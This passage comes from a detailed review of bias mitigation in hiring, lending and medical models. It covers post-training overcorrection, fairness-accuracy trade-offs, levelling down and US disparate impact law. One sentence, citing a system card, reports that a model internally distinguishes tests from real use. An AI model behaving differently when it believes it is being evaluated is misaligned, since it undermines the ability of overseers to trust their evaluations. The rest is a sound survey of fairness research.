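For employment, unlearning and augmentation together nearly closed the gap, and accuracy rose slightly. For credit risk, augmentation closed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Nothing made much difference to the income gap, which probably comes mainly from the records and not from stereotypes in the language model. Unlearning never reduced Llama's accuracy here, but on its own it did little to narrow the gaps.

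Unlearning could also backfire. When Arzaghi and colleagues trained Llama to answer the credit question directly, unlearning widened the selection rate gap from 5.0 to 11.8 points. The credit dataset is small, so chance may explain some of the increase. Still, a lender can't assume that a model with fewer stereotypes will make fairer loans, and would have to measure the fairness of the loan decisions themselves.

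### Overcorrection in post-training

The developer's own post-training affects the most people, since every customer gets the result. Developers publish some tests of the finished product. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers the BBQ bias benchmark, political even-handedness and election integrity, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes bias among the standard safety tests. The Sonnet 5 card reports that the model's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

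Such tests can't show which part of training produced a bias. Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the tilt towards women and Black candidates in their CV audit, but didn't test this. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. Each version made 70,800 choices between two CVs, across 177 occupations. The CVs differed in qualifications and stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

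The middle column below shows a candidate's chance of beating an equally qualified rival, calculated from the published estimates for all 20 post-trained models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column comes from the ten pairs.

| | Chance of being chosen after post-training | Size of effect after post-training, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against a man | 53% | 5.0 times |
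| Black candidate against a white one | 52% | 5.1 times |
| Disabled candidate against a non-disabled one | 48% | 2.5 times |
| Qualifications | | 3.4 to 4.5 times |

Post-training clearly amplifies the role of demographics, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the last row shows that the overcorrection is more modest than a fivefold increase suggests. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and gave little weight to anything in the CV, including qualifications. Post-training made them respond more strongly to all of it. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by about 10% to 50%, and the penalty for disability shrank.

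It also did not extend to disabled people, perhaps because of the examples developers use in training. Of the model families in the study, only Olmo 3 has fully open training data, so Wang and colleagues examined its 110,295 post-training examples on safety. Disability came up nearly as often as race or gender, but examples defending disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. Nobody has added the missing examples and retrained the model to see whether the penalty for disability goes away. Wang and colleagues put that penalty at 6% fewer positive responses from the models, already much smaller than the 41% from human employers.

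The Singapore results suggest that fixing overcorrection by pushing a model the other way is risky. When Tan and colleagues had models score CVs and shortlist the best, CVs with typically male hobbies and activities ranked higher than those with typically female ones in all four ethnic groups. Training a model to favour women less could widen that gap. Affine editing and the gap penalty in unlearning are both designed to reach a midpoint, so they don't depend on anyone correctly judging which group the model favours.

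### When the attribute should matter

Most of these methods are designed to make the model ignore a sensitive attribute. This is easy to defend for race in a CV screen, but often isn't in medicine, because a patient's sex affects which illnesses are likely.

A mitigation designed for hiring could do harm in a clinic, where a patient's sex sometimes changes the right answer. Augmenting training data with gender-reversed examples would teach a model that it never does. A Fairness Reward Model that penalises any mention of a group could give less weight to an attempt that correctly took sex into account. Moving activations to the midpoint between male and female might blur a distinction that a diagnosis depends on, and an average score on a general exam could easily fail to reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks intended this edit for decisions such as whom to interview, not as a way to remove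 every association with race or gender.

This is a reason to prefer mitigations that an organisation can switch on for one task. A hospital that runs its own model could apply the edit when using the model to screen job applicants and leave it off when using it to read patients' notes. Post-training doesn't allow this, because both tasks would use the same post-trained model.

Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation and not just identical treatment. If an employer removes every reference to disability from a job application, the model can't penalise the candidate for a disability, but nobody will see a request for a sign-language interpreter either. The employer could instead keep such requests out of the model's input and send them to the person who arranges interviews.

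## What mitigation costs in accuracy, and who bears it

Some of the mitigations described so far barely reduced accuracy, such as Hall and colleagues' fairness-weighted vote on the COMPAS data. Others reduced it severely, such as the anti-bias prompt that left Llama-3-8B almost unable to answer questions whose answers were in the text. Researchers who have compared many methods disagree about which result is typical, largely because they define accuracy differently, close different gaps between groups, and use different baselines.

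### Why an optimal model can only lose

A model is optimal if no other model could get more decisions right with the same information about the applicants. A fairness condition rules out some models, and the best one left can't be more accurate than the optimal model. It can be equally accurate if the optimal model meets the condition.

The size of the loss depends on the scores of the people whose decisions change. If an applicant repays with probability s, approval is right with probability s and refusal with probability 1 − s. A lender that wants as many correct decisions as possible approves everyone above 0.5. Reversing one of its decisions then costs, on average,

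|2s − 1| correct decisions.

Reversing a decision loses 0.2 correct decisions on average if the person's score is 0.6 or 0.4, and 0.9 if it is 0.95. In the worked example, the lender reached statistical parity by reversing 200 decisions about people with repayment chances of 60% or 40%, so it lost 200 × 0.2 = 40 correct decisions.

Counting money instead of correct decisions moves the threshold but doesn't separate the groups. As Cruz and Hardt prove in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), if scores are calibrated in each group, the cheapest threshold is the same for every group:

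threshold = cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal).

If the lender loses £400 on a default and forgoes £100 by rejecting a good payer, the most profitable threshold is 0.8, which the lender used at the start. Using different thresholds for A and B therefore costs the lender money if anyone's score falls between them.

### Why the measure and the base rates matter

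How much accuracy the lender loses depends on which gap it has to close. The table shows the loss for the lender's model and for a hypothetical model that predicts perfectly, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| Condition | Lender's model (84% accurate) | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 0 points | 0 points |
| Equalized odds | up to 4 points | 0 points |
| Statistical parity | 2 points | 10 points |

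Equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy because the true positive rates already match. Equalized odds reduces it by 4 points because the lottery described earlier adds 80 wrong approvals in B. A better adjustment might reduce accuracy less.

Unlike the other two conditions, parity reduces accuracy even when the model is perfect. A perfect model approves only people who will repay, so to equalise the selection rates the lender must refuse good payers in A, approve defaulters in B, or do some of each. Any common rate between 30% and 50% takes 200 wrong decisions. Better prediction therefore increases the accuracy lost to parity and reduces the accuracy lost to equalized odds. If both groups repaid at the same rate, a perfect model would meet all three conditions without losing accuracy.

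The accuracy lost to mitigation also tends to look small when a model predicts poorly. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, each reversed decision loses an average of 2 × accuracy − 1 correct decisions. This loss is 0.68 for the lender's model but only 0.30 for a model that is right 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of models on the COMPAS data.

### Imperfect models and wrong labels

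Real models are rarely optimal, and adding a fairness condition can improve a badly trained one. Cruz and Hardt found that some models trained for fairness were more accurate on new data than ordinary models of the same type. They suggest extra computing time may explain this, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train. They also cite research in which fairness training helped models handle mislabelled examples from rare groups. Equally accurate models can have different disparities between groups, so a developer who trains several may find one with a smaller disparity without losing accuracy.

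Wrong labels are a more serious problem for the theory, because they make the measured loss unreliable. Suppose that 30 of the 60 recorded defaulters among the 100 people the lender newly approved in B had in fact repaid. Then 70 of the 100 were good payers, and approving them gained 40 correct decisions instead of losing 20. Subtracting the 20 lost in A leaves a net gain of 20. But if the lender tested the change on its own records, it would still measure a net loss of 40.

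An accuracy figure shows how mitigation affected a model's performance only if the labels correctly record what the model is meant to predict. Someone who judged Obermeyer and colleagues' retrained hospital model by how well it found expensive patients would have seen a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, even though the model had become better at finding patients who needed care.

### Eleven thousand models

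A comparison of mitigation methods can be misleading if one method starts from a better underlying model than another, or if one closes 90% of a gap while another closes all of it. Cruz and Hardt set out to remove both problems.

They used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as income, employment and commuting time, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and a sixth from a smaller survey of medical care. For each task they trained 1,000 models: 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method, including some with no fairness method. They then repeated the five census tasks with two racial groups instead of four, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

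To compare the models fairly, they invented a step called unprocessing. Separate thresholds normally take an accurate model and make its error rates more equal. Unprocessing goes the other way. It takes a model that someone has trained to be fair and picks whatever thresholds make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This reveals how good the model's scores are underneath. The procedure on each task was:

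1. Unprocess all 1,000 models and pick the one with the highest accuracy.
2. Set thresholds for each group on that single model, allowing a maximum gap in error rates of 0, then 1 percentage point, then 2, and so on.
3. Compare the resulting accuracy at each gap with that of all 1,000 original models, on people none of them had seen.

On every task, the single most accurate model with separate thresholds matched or beat every other method, within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training was among the best of the other methods, but it took at least ten times as long as training an ordinary model. Methods that altered the data before training did worst.

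On three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model before threshold adjustment came from a fairness method. Those methods had evidently found good scores, but adjusting the thresholds still gave the best trade-off. This agrees with a theorem of Hardt and colleagues that if a model is close to optimal, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best possible approach under equalized odds. Artificial counterexamples exist, but none appeared among the 11,000 models.

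This is strong evidence about which method loses the least accuracy, but accuracy can still fall as the permitted gap shrinks. Exact equality can force the lender to randomise some decisions, though in one of the paper's illustrations a tolerance of 5 points removed the need for that. The study covers only equalized odds and only tabular data (records laid out in rows and columns). Separate thresholds may also be unlawful.

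The size of the gap also depended on which groups were compared. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap in error rates of 38 points across four racial groups, but 16 points when only Black and white people were included. On two other tasks with two groups, the gap was under 1 point before any mitigation, so a method tested on them would appear to work very well without having achieved anything.

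### When places are limited

Many public programmes can't help everyone who qualifies, so the question is whom to put on a short list. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such cases. They had worked on three with the agencies concerned:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of being jailed again.
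- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the apartment buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the 10,000 pupils in San Salvador most likely to drop out, from about 300,000.

The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and assumed a service that could help 1,000 appeals at risk of failing.

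Accuracy here means precision, the share of people on the list who would have been jailed or dropped out. Fairness means equal opportunity, where people who need help have the same chance of being on the list whatever their group. Rodolfa and colleagues ranked the people in each group by score and, at each rank, calculated the share of the group's members in need that a list ending there would include. They then merged the rankings in order of that share until the places ran out. This set the number of places for each group, and they tested those numbers on people from a later period.

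The unadjusted models had large disparities. In Johnson County, the chosen models reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people in need. Adjustment made the two rates nearly equal. Precision changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Results varied more for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the people in the Johnson County data.

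Suppose, as an invented example, that the county moves 50 of its 500 places from white to Black residents. The people it drops each had a 50% chance of returning to jail, and the people it adds each have a 48% chance. Those 50 places now go to 24 people who needed help instead of 25, so precision across the list falls by 0.2 percentage points. On a short list, people just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same chance of needing help, so swapping them lowers precision only slightly.

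Overall accuracy does not show that 25 people who needed support no longer get it. When the number of places is fixed, someone has to go without, and a fairness rule only changes who. The people who lose their place are worse off, even though spreading the losses evenly seems easy to defend.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect mitigation to reduce accuracy more where a programme has more places or where the model predicts much less well for one group. With more places, the cut-off falls further down the ranking, where fewer people need help, so the programme has to move each group's cut-off further to close the same gap. Both conditions could help explain why equal opportunity cost more for the imaginary lender that Hardt and colleagues studied. That lender could approve as many good borrowers as it could find, and its scores were less informative for some racial groups.

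### The same method on two tasks

Results also vary between tasks, even with the same measure and method. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional mitigation methods with eight ways of prompting a language model, on six tasks drawn from three standard datasets on income, reoffending and credit card default. The table shows some of the results for the conventional methods. Each entry gives accuracy, then the gaps between men and women in selection rate and in equal opportunity, in percentage points.

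| Method | High income | No reoffending (COMPAS data) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% / 18.1 / 9.6 | 64.6% / 28.4 / 22.1 |
| Weakening correlations with sex in the data | 84.5% / 13.3 / 2.8 | 65.1% / 6.0 / 4.6 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% / 4.8 / 21.8 | 65.0% / 34.8 / 26.9 |
| Adjusting outputs towards equalized odds | 82.6% / 10.5 / 3.7 | 60.9% / 4.0 / 2.5 |
| Changing borderline decisions | 77.6% / 3.6 / 15.7 | 64.7% / 5.7 / 4.2 |

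Changing borderline decisions nearly closed the selection rate gap on both tasks. Accuracy fell by more than 7 points on the income task but did not fall on the reoffending task. This is probably because, according to the formula for reversed decisions, the average reversal loses about 0.7 correct decisions on the income task and 0.3 on the reoffending task. Selection rates in the COMPAS reoffending data can be equalised with little loss of accuracy largely because nobody can predict the outcomes in those data well.

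On the income data, adversarial training cut the selection rate gap by almost three-quarters and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but it more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. On the reoffending data, it widened both gaps. Reporting only accuracy and selection rates on the income data would have made the method appear to reduce bias with little loss of accuracy.

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 16 worked examples in each prompt, chosen in various ways to reduce bias. On average, conventional methods still had selection rate gaps about half as large and were 11% more accurate in relative terms. With no examples, GPT-4o-mini's selection rates on the COMPAS data differed by 61 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 29 for conventional models without mitigation. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional methods on the income task.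 Newer models might do better, but cheap statistical methods already work well on these tasks.

Earlier papers had reported good results for such prompts. Li and colleagues traced much of this to test sets with equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of high and low earners within each sex. The average selection rate gap between the sexes was 7.4 points on those sets, compared with 16.2 on ordinary random samples.

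If the lender keeps the same decision rules but tests them on balanced groups, in which half the people would repay, Group A's selection rate stays at 50% and Group B's rises from 30% to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 8.6% ≈ 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to under 6 because the test removes the difference in base rates that caused most of it, but the lender's actual applicants are no better off.

Further training on the full dataset improved the language models a good deal. It made them more accurate than the conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons, but not significantly fairer in any of 18. Training for each task took about an hour of computing and cost about $8, which is trivial for a bank, so the reason not to use a language model here is the lack of any clear benefit.

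### One group's gain and another's loss

An average can stay flat while people in one group gain and people in another lose. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the groups separately. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, made from five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each test 20 times. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for five of the methods across the 32 tasks that had one sensitive attribute and two groups.

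| Method | Selection rate, advantaged | Selection rate, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Adversarial training | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Adjusting outputs towards equalized odds | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| Adding synthetic records (FairSMOTE) | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
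| Masking the sensitive attribute (FairMask) | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

Across all eight methods, the advantaged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The more a method narrowed the gap, the more one group tended to gain and the other to lose.

On tabular data, mitigation usually moves favourable decisions from one group to the other, and this pattern held for every method tested. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which overstates it, because adding synthetic records raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by more than twice as much as it lowered the other group's. The groups also differ in size, so equal changes in rates can affect different numbers of people.

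When two attributes, such as sex and race, were considered together, the most favoured of the four groups usually lost and the least favoured usually gained. Results for the groups in between were mixed, with the second most favoured gaining in 23 cases and losing in 25. Comparing only men with women would miss these differences.

Some of the gains are also dubious. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of cases, so more of its unqualified members received a favourable decision. That may be welcome when the decision is a place on a training course, but not when it is a loan they can't repay.

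Chen and colleagues then tried to avoid making the advantaged group worse off. They applied MirrorFair, which they rated the best of the eight methods, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to both groups, this version gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks. The disadvantaged group did just as well in nearly all of them, and accuracy was about the same. But the selection rate gap was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one.

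Nobody in the advantaged group can lose out under this version, because it does not change their decisions. Its accuracy looks good partly because it is compared with the full method and not with the original model. It also requires more favourable decisions overall. The selection rate rose by 3.3 points, against 2.3 for the full method, and a company with only ten interviews to offer cannot add more.

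A cruder version kept the advantaged group's decisions and lowered the other group's threshold until the selection rates matched. It was less accurate than the full method in 24 of the 32 tasks. It is possible to select more people from the disadvantaged group without rejecting anyone who would otherwise be selected, but closing the whole gap this way greatly reduces accuracy.

Two of the five datasets are also poor. Cruz and Hardt refused to use the COMPAS data because ProPublica made errors when assembling them. They also rejected the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people from the 1970s and don't reliably record their sex.

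### Levelling down

Closing a gap between groups can also harm one group without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of 100 future cancers in Black patients and 80 of 100 in white patients. The hospital can relabel borderline Black patients as high-risk, which raises the 60 to, say, 70 before the number of unnecessary scans becomes unacceptable. It can then close the remaining gap of 10 only by relabeling some white patients as low-risk, which causes the model to miss 10 more of their cancers and helps no Black patient.

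A fairness measure requires a number, such as the approval rate, to be equal for two groups, but doesn't require it to be high. A model that approves everybody satisfies statistical parity, and so does one that approves nobody. Developers therefore ask for the most accurate model that satisfies the measure. Reversing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases, so the software raises one group's approval rate and lowers the other's.

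In the lending example, accuracy falls further if the lender reaches parity without lowering group A's approval rate. Approving 40% of each group led to 40 fewer correct decisions. Leaving group A's rate unchanged would mean approving 200 more people in group B, where only 60 of those previously refused would repay. At least 140 of the new loans would default, and accuracy would fall to 80% at best.

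Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean any loss to the better-off group that isn't needed for the other group's gain, even if the other group does gain. They ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the better-off group got worse results and the worse-off group got better ones. They concede that this alone doesn't show whether the loss was necessary. If the term covered only cases where the worse-off group gains nothing, it would exclude these examples and most of the cases that Chen and colleagues studied.

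One of the language models that Li and colleagues trained to predict income from tabular data had a selection rate gap of 16.8 points between the sexes. After they removed the parts of the data linked to sex, the gap was 1.7 points. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%, but this understates the loss. Only about a quarter of the people in the dataset are high earners, so a model can miss most of them and still be right about most people. The gap shrank because the model hardly selected anyone. The published figures imply that the share of high earners it found fell from about 64% to 15%.

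A reader who saw only the gap between groups would have called this a success. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness research usually reports only this gap, which hides who gained and who lost. Publishing each group's rates before and after mitigation would show this, and it is hard to see a good reason not to.

Their wider argument is that levelling down treats equality as the only thing that matters. They draw support from several theories of justice, including the views that the worst off should have priority and that everyone should have enough. They also argue that taking a benefit away from everybody can insult the people who asked to share it. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ordered it to desegregate them, which left Black and white residents equally without access.

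They think it is sometimes acceptable to make one group worse off for the sake of equality. A college that has long spent lavishly on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, so it has to cut the men's budget to be fair. Benton County, Oregon, protested against the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage by temporarily refusing marriage licences to everyone while the courts decided the issue. Neither exception applies to cancer screening, because detecting a white patient's tumour doesn't stop the hospital from detecting a Black patient's.

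The objection seems right for medical tests and other cases where a correct answer for one person takes nothing from anyone else. It is much weaker for jobs, school places or the 500 places in Johnson County, where helping one group means helping another less. As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as catching at least 70% of cancers. A hospital could meet that minimum without harming white patients, although a gap between groups might remain.

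### Images, where more varied data helped

The worst examples of levelling down come from image recognition. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review by Dominik Zietlow and others, which found that most fairness methods for images narrowed the equal opportunity gap by lowering the average true positive rate in every group. Large image networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, so they may appear to meet a fairness condition in training but fail it on new images. Chen and colleagues think this is why their results differed. Their tabular models made errors on 9% of the training data, and the effects on each group were similar in training and testing.

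Careless comparison can also make a method look better than it is. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) first carefully tuned an ordinary model with no fairness method. On each of seven image datasets, they chose the version that came closest to the best result seen for both groups. They then tuned 13 other methods, in a project that took over 10,000 hours on high-end processors. They counted a method as successful if it served both groups at least as well as the ordinary model did.

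Most of the methods failed that test more often than they passed it. One that penalises gaps during training never passed, and did worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets. Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-served group, passed on one dataset and also did worse for both groups on five. Sagawa and colleagues reported large gains from Group DRO, but they defined groups by outcome as well as attribute (blond men were one group), whereas Tan and colleagues compared only men with women, or one skin type with another. Another method passed on all seven datasets when the researchers were choosing its settings, but on only two when they tested it on new images.

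The exception was RandAugment, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the pictures and wasn't designed for fairness. The table compares RandAugment with the tuned ordinary model. The figures are accuracy, except for the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where they are AUC. AUC measures how well the model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

| Dataset (groups compared) | Overall | Worse-served group | Gap |
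|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (sex) | 86.6 → 86.7 | 83.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| UTKFace (race) | 92.8 → 93.2 | 91.8 → 92.2 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| FairFace (sex) | 66.8 → 68.4 | 66.3 → 67.7 | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| Facet (sex) | 67.6 → 67.8 | 64.3 → 64.9 | 4.3 → 3.8 |
| HAM10000 (age) | 88.4 → 89.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 4.1 → 5.0 |
| Fitz17k (skin type) | 89.7 → 91.3 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 2.9 → 2.5 |
| Waterbirds | 85.6 → 86.1 | 84.2 → 84.5 | 2.9 → 3.1 |

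Tan and colleagues conclude that augmentation improves both fairness and accuracy, but whether it improves fairness depends on what fairness means. The worse-served group did better, or at least no worse, on all seven datasets, though the gap between groups clearly narrowed on only two. This is the reverse of levelling down. A strict egalitarian would call augmentation a failure on the other five datasets, but most patients with darker skin would presumably prefer the better diagnosis.

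Bigger models did not close the gaps either. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, which handles both pictures and text, was a point more accurate on average than the smallest, but its average gap was half a point wider.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Rodolfa and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy because they equalised true positive rates on short lists, which only required swapping people who were ranked almost equally. Statistical parity was expensive for Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender because base rates of default differed greatly between racial groups. Both results follow from the same arithmetic, and neither is a general estimate of the loss from making decisions fairer.

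The measured effect of a fairness method also depends on the baseline. Almost any change to a poorly tuned model can improve accuracy and fairness together, and the improvement may have nothing to do with the fairness method. On images, most of these apparent gains disappear when the ordinary model is tuned first. On tabular data, an equally strong baseline is the most accurate model with separate thresholds for each group. Without that comparison, there is little evidence that a new method for equalized odds is an improvement.

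For the people affected, the most important question may be whose accuracy a study counts. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, overall accuracy fell only slightly, but the model missed clearly more high earners among men, with almost no improvement for women. An overall figure would also have looked fine in Johnson County, where the swap was much easier to justify.

The table shows where each method has reduced a disparity without a material loss of accuracy, and how reliable the evidence is.

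| Method | Where it reduced a disparity at little or no cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels | Where the old label measured the wrong thing and a more direct measure existed, as with illness and hospital spending | Strong for that case; courts and police have no comparable measure of undetected crime |
| Separate thresholds | On short lists, with equal opportunity as the aim (Rodolfa and colleagues) | Good for low cost in four programmes. Strong that no tested method is cheaper for equalized odds on tabular data (Cruz and Hardt). Parity can be expensive |
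| Reweighing and other changes to training data | On some tabular tasks, such as predicting reoffending (Li and colleagues) | Mixed. The advantaged group usually loses, and Amsterdam's correction did not hold in live use |
| Constrained training | On tabular data, where it sometimes came close to separate thresholds | Good that it works; no sign that it beats thresholds when the lender may use them |
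| Adversarial training | For selection rates on income data | Weak. It widened other gaps there and both gaps on reoffending |
| Mitigation for the disadvantaged group only | Where the organisation can make more favourable decisions (Chen and colleagues) | Weak. One preliminary test, mostly against another mitigation, with larger gaps left over |
| Group DRO | For rare groups in image and text tasks with clear right answers, at a cost of 1 to 4 points | Mixed. It rarely helped in the comparison by Tan and colleagues |
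| Augmenting images | On seven image datasets, if the aim is better results for the worse-served group | Moderate. One careful benchmark; the gap itself narrowed on two datasets |
| Editing a language model's internal activity | In interview decisions, with small losses on a general exam | Promising, but nobody has tested whether the model still picks the best candidates |
| Fairness-weighted voting | Where a language model writes its bias down | Limited to one study of small models |
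| Telling a language model to be fair | With the mildest wording on older models, and in bare CV prompts | Weak. Stronger wording cost a lot of accuracy, and realistic details brought the bias back |

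## US discrimination law and the search for less discriminatory models

Setting a separate threshold for each group loses the least accuracy on tabular data, but an American employer that did this with applicants would almost certainly break the law. US law forbids employers, lenders and landlords to treat people differently because of race or sex, and it has also forbidden neutral practices that exclude more of one group than another without good reason. A developer who narrows a gap between groups to satisfy the second rule can break the first.

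### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, as when a lender demands a higher score from Black applicants than from white ones. The claimant usually has to show that the decision-maker discriminated on purpose or explicitly took the characteristic into account. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of majority groups have the same protection as everyone else. Several language models in recent CV audits favoured women and Black candidates, so an employer that relied on one could face claims from men or white applicants. Intent would be hard to settle, because the name affects the model's output, possibly without anyone at the company knowing.

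Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

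Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe broadly the same three steps for jobs, housing and credit:

1. The claimant shows that a practice causes a disparity.
2. The defendant justifies the practice. In employment, it must be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another practice or model that serves the same need about as well with a smaller disparity.

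### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, investigators need some idea of how large a disparity has to be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, and three other agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The agencies wrote the rule for employment, but the same calculation works for loans:

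30% (group B) / 50% (group A) = 0.6.

The lender's ratio in the worked example is 0.6, well below 0.8. That doesn't make its model unlawful, because the four-fifths rule is only a rough screen. An employer that hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another also has a ratio of 0.6, quite possibly by chance.

A practice can pass the four-fifths test and still be seriously unfair. The callback rates that Kline and colleagues found for Black and white names give a ratio of 0.92, which passes, but an employer that turned someone away for having a Black name would be engaging in disparate treatment. The result also depends on comparing approval rates rather than refusal rates. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83, even though the lender refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

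At the second step, the lender could point out that 80% of the people it approves in each group repay. The case would then probably depend on whether another model could do as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

### Equally accurate models that choose different people

Lawyers used to argue about this third step by comparing one test with another. With software it becomes a technical task, because developers can build many models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Who gets a loan can depend on which variables a developer includes, how they fill in missing records, how complex they make the model, and even the random numbers used in training.

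Suppose the lender replaces length of credit history with rent payments and gets a second model.

| | A, first model | A, second model | B, first model | B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 460 | 300 | 340 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 370 | 240 | 270 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

Both models approve 800 people, of whom 640 repay, and both correctly classify 84% of all applicants. The second raises the four-fifths ratio from 0.60 to 0.74 and cuts the selection rate gap from 20 percentage points to 12. If the two models cost about the same to run, the lender has no obvious business reason to prefer the first.

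Thirty people in A who would have repaid lose their loans, and 30 in B gain them. The equal opportunity gap goes from zero to 16 points in B's favour. Under disparate impact law, models are compared mainly by selection rates, so a model can count as less discriminatory even when another reasonable measure of fairness has got worse.

### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to look for less discriminatory models before they deploy one that has a disparate impact. At present, the claimant usually has to find the alternative, but a rejected borrower has neither the lender's data nor its staff. Developers already compare many versions of a model to find the most accurate, so also recording each version's selection rates would add little work.

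Black and colleagues argue that a lender can hardly call a model a "necessity" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would therefore make the search part of the defendant's burden at the second step. Some appeal courts took a similar view soon after *Griggs*. In 1975, however, the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as something the claimant could do at the third step, and this became the standard approach. The 1978 guidelines still expected employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test.

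In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made alternatives harder to prove. In 1991 Congress restored the law on alternatives as it had stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. This did little to clarify the law, because the earlier cases had never settled whether an alternative must be exactly as effective as the challenged practice, or how much extra cost a defendant has to accept.

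Under the proposed duty, a company would need data on applicants' groups (or a way to infer them), tests for disparate impact before and after deployment, a search for alternatives, and a procedure for adopting one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. How much it had to spend would depend on its resources, the size of the disparity and what its competitors do.

The paper's main real case is Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input variables and adjusted its training settings. Several of the resulting models had smaller disparities, and their performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original's.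 Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether one model performs as well as another.

Black and colleagues take this as evidence that a limited search can succeed, but it is equally good evidence that "equally accurate" needs a definition. If a lender tests a model on 2,000 applicants and finds it 84% accurate, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. Another model that is one percentage point less accurate falls within that margin, but it would make 10,000 more wrong decisions over a million applications. A lender can reasonably object to those extra errors, though it could also use the margin of error as an excuse never to change its model.

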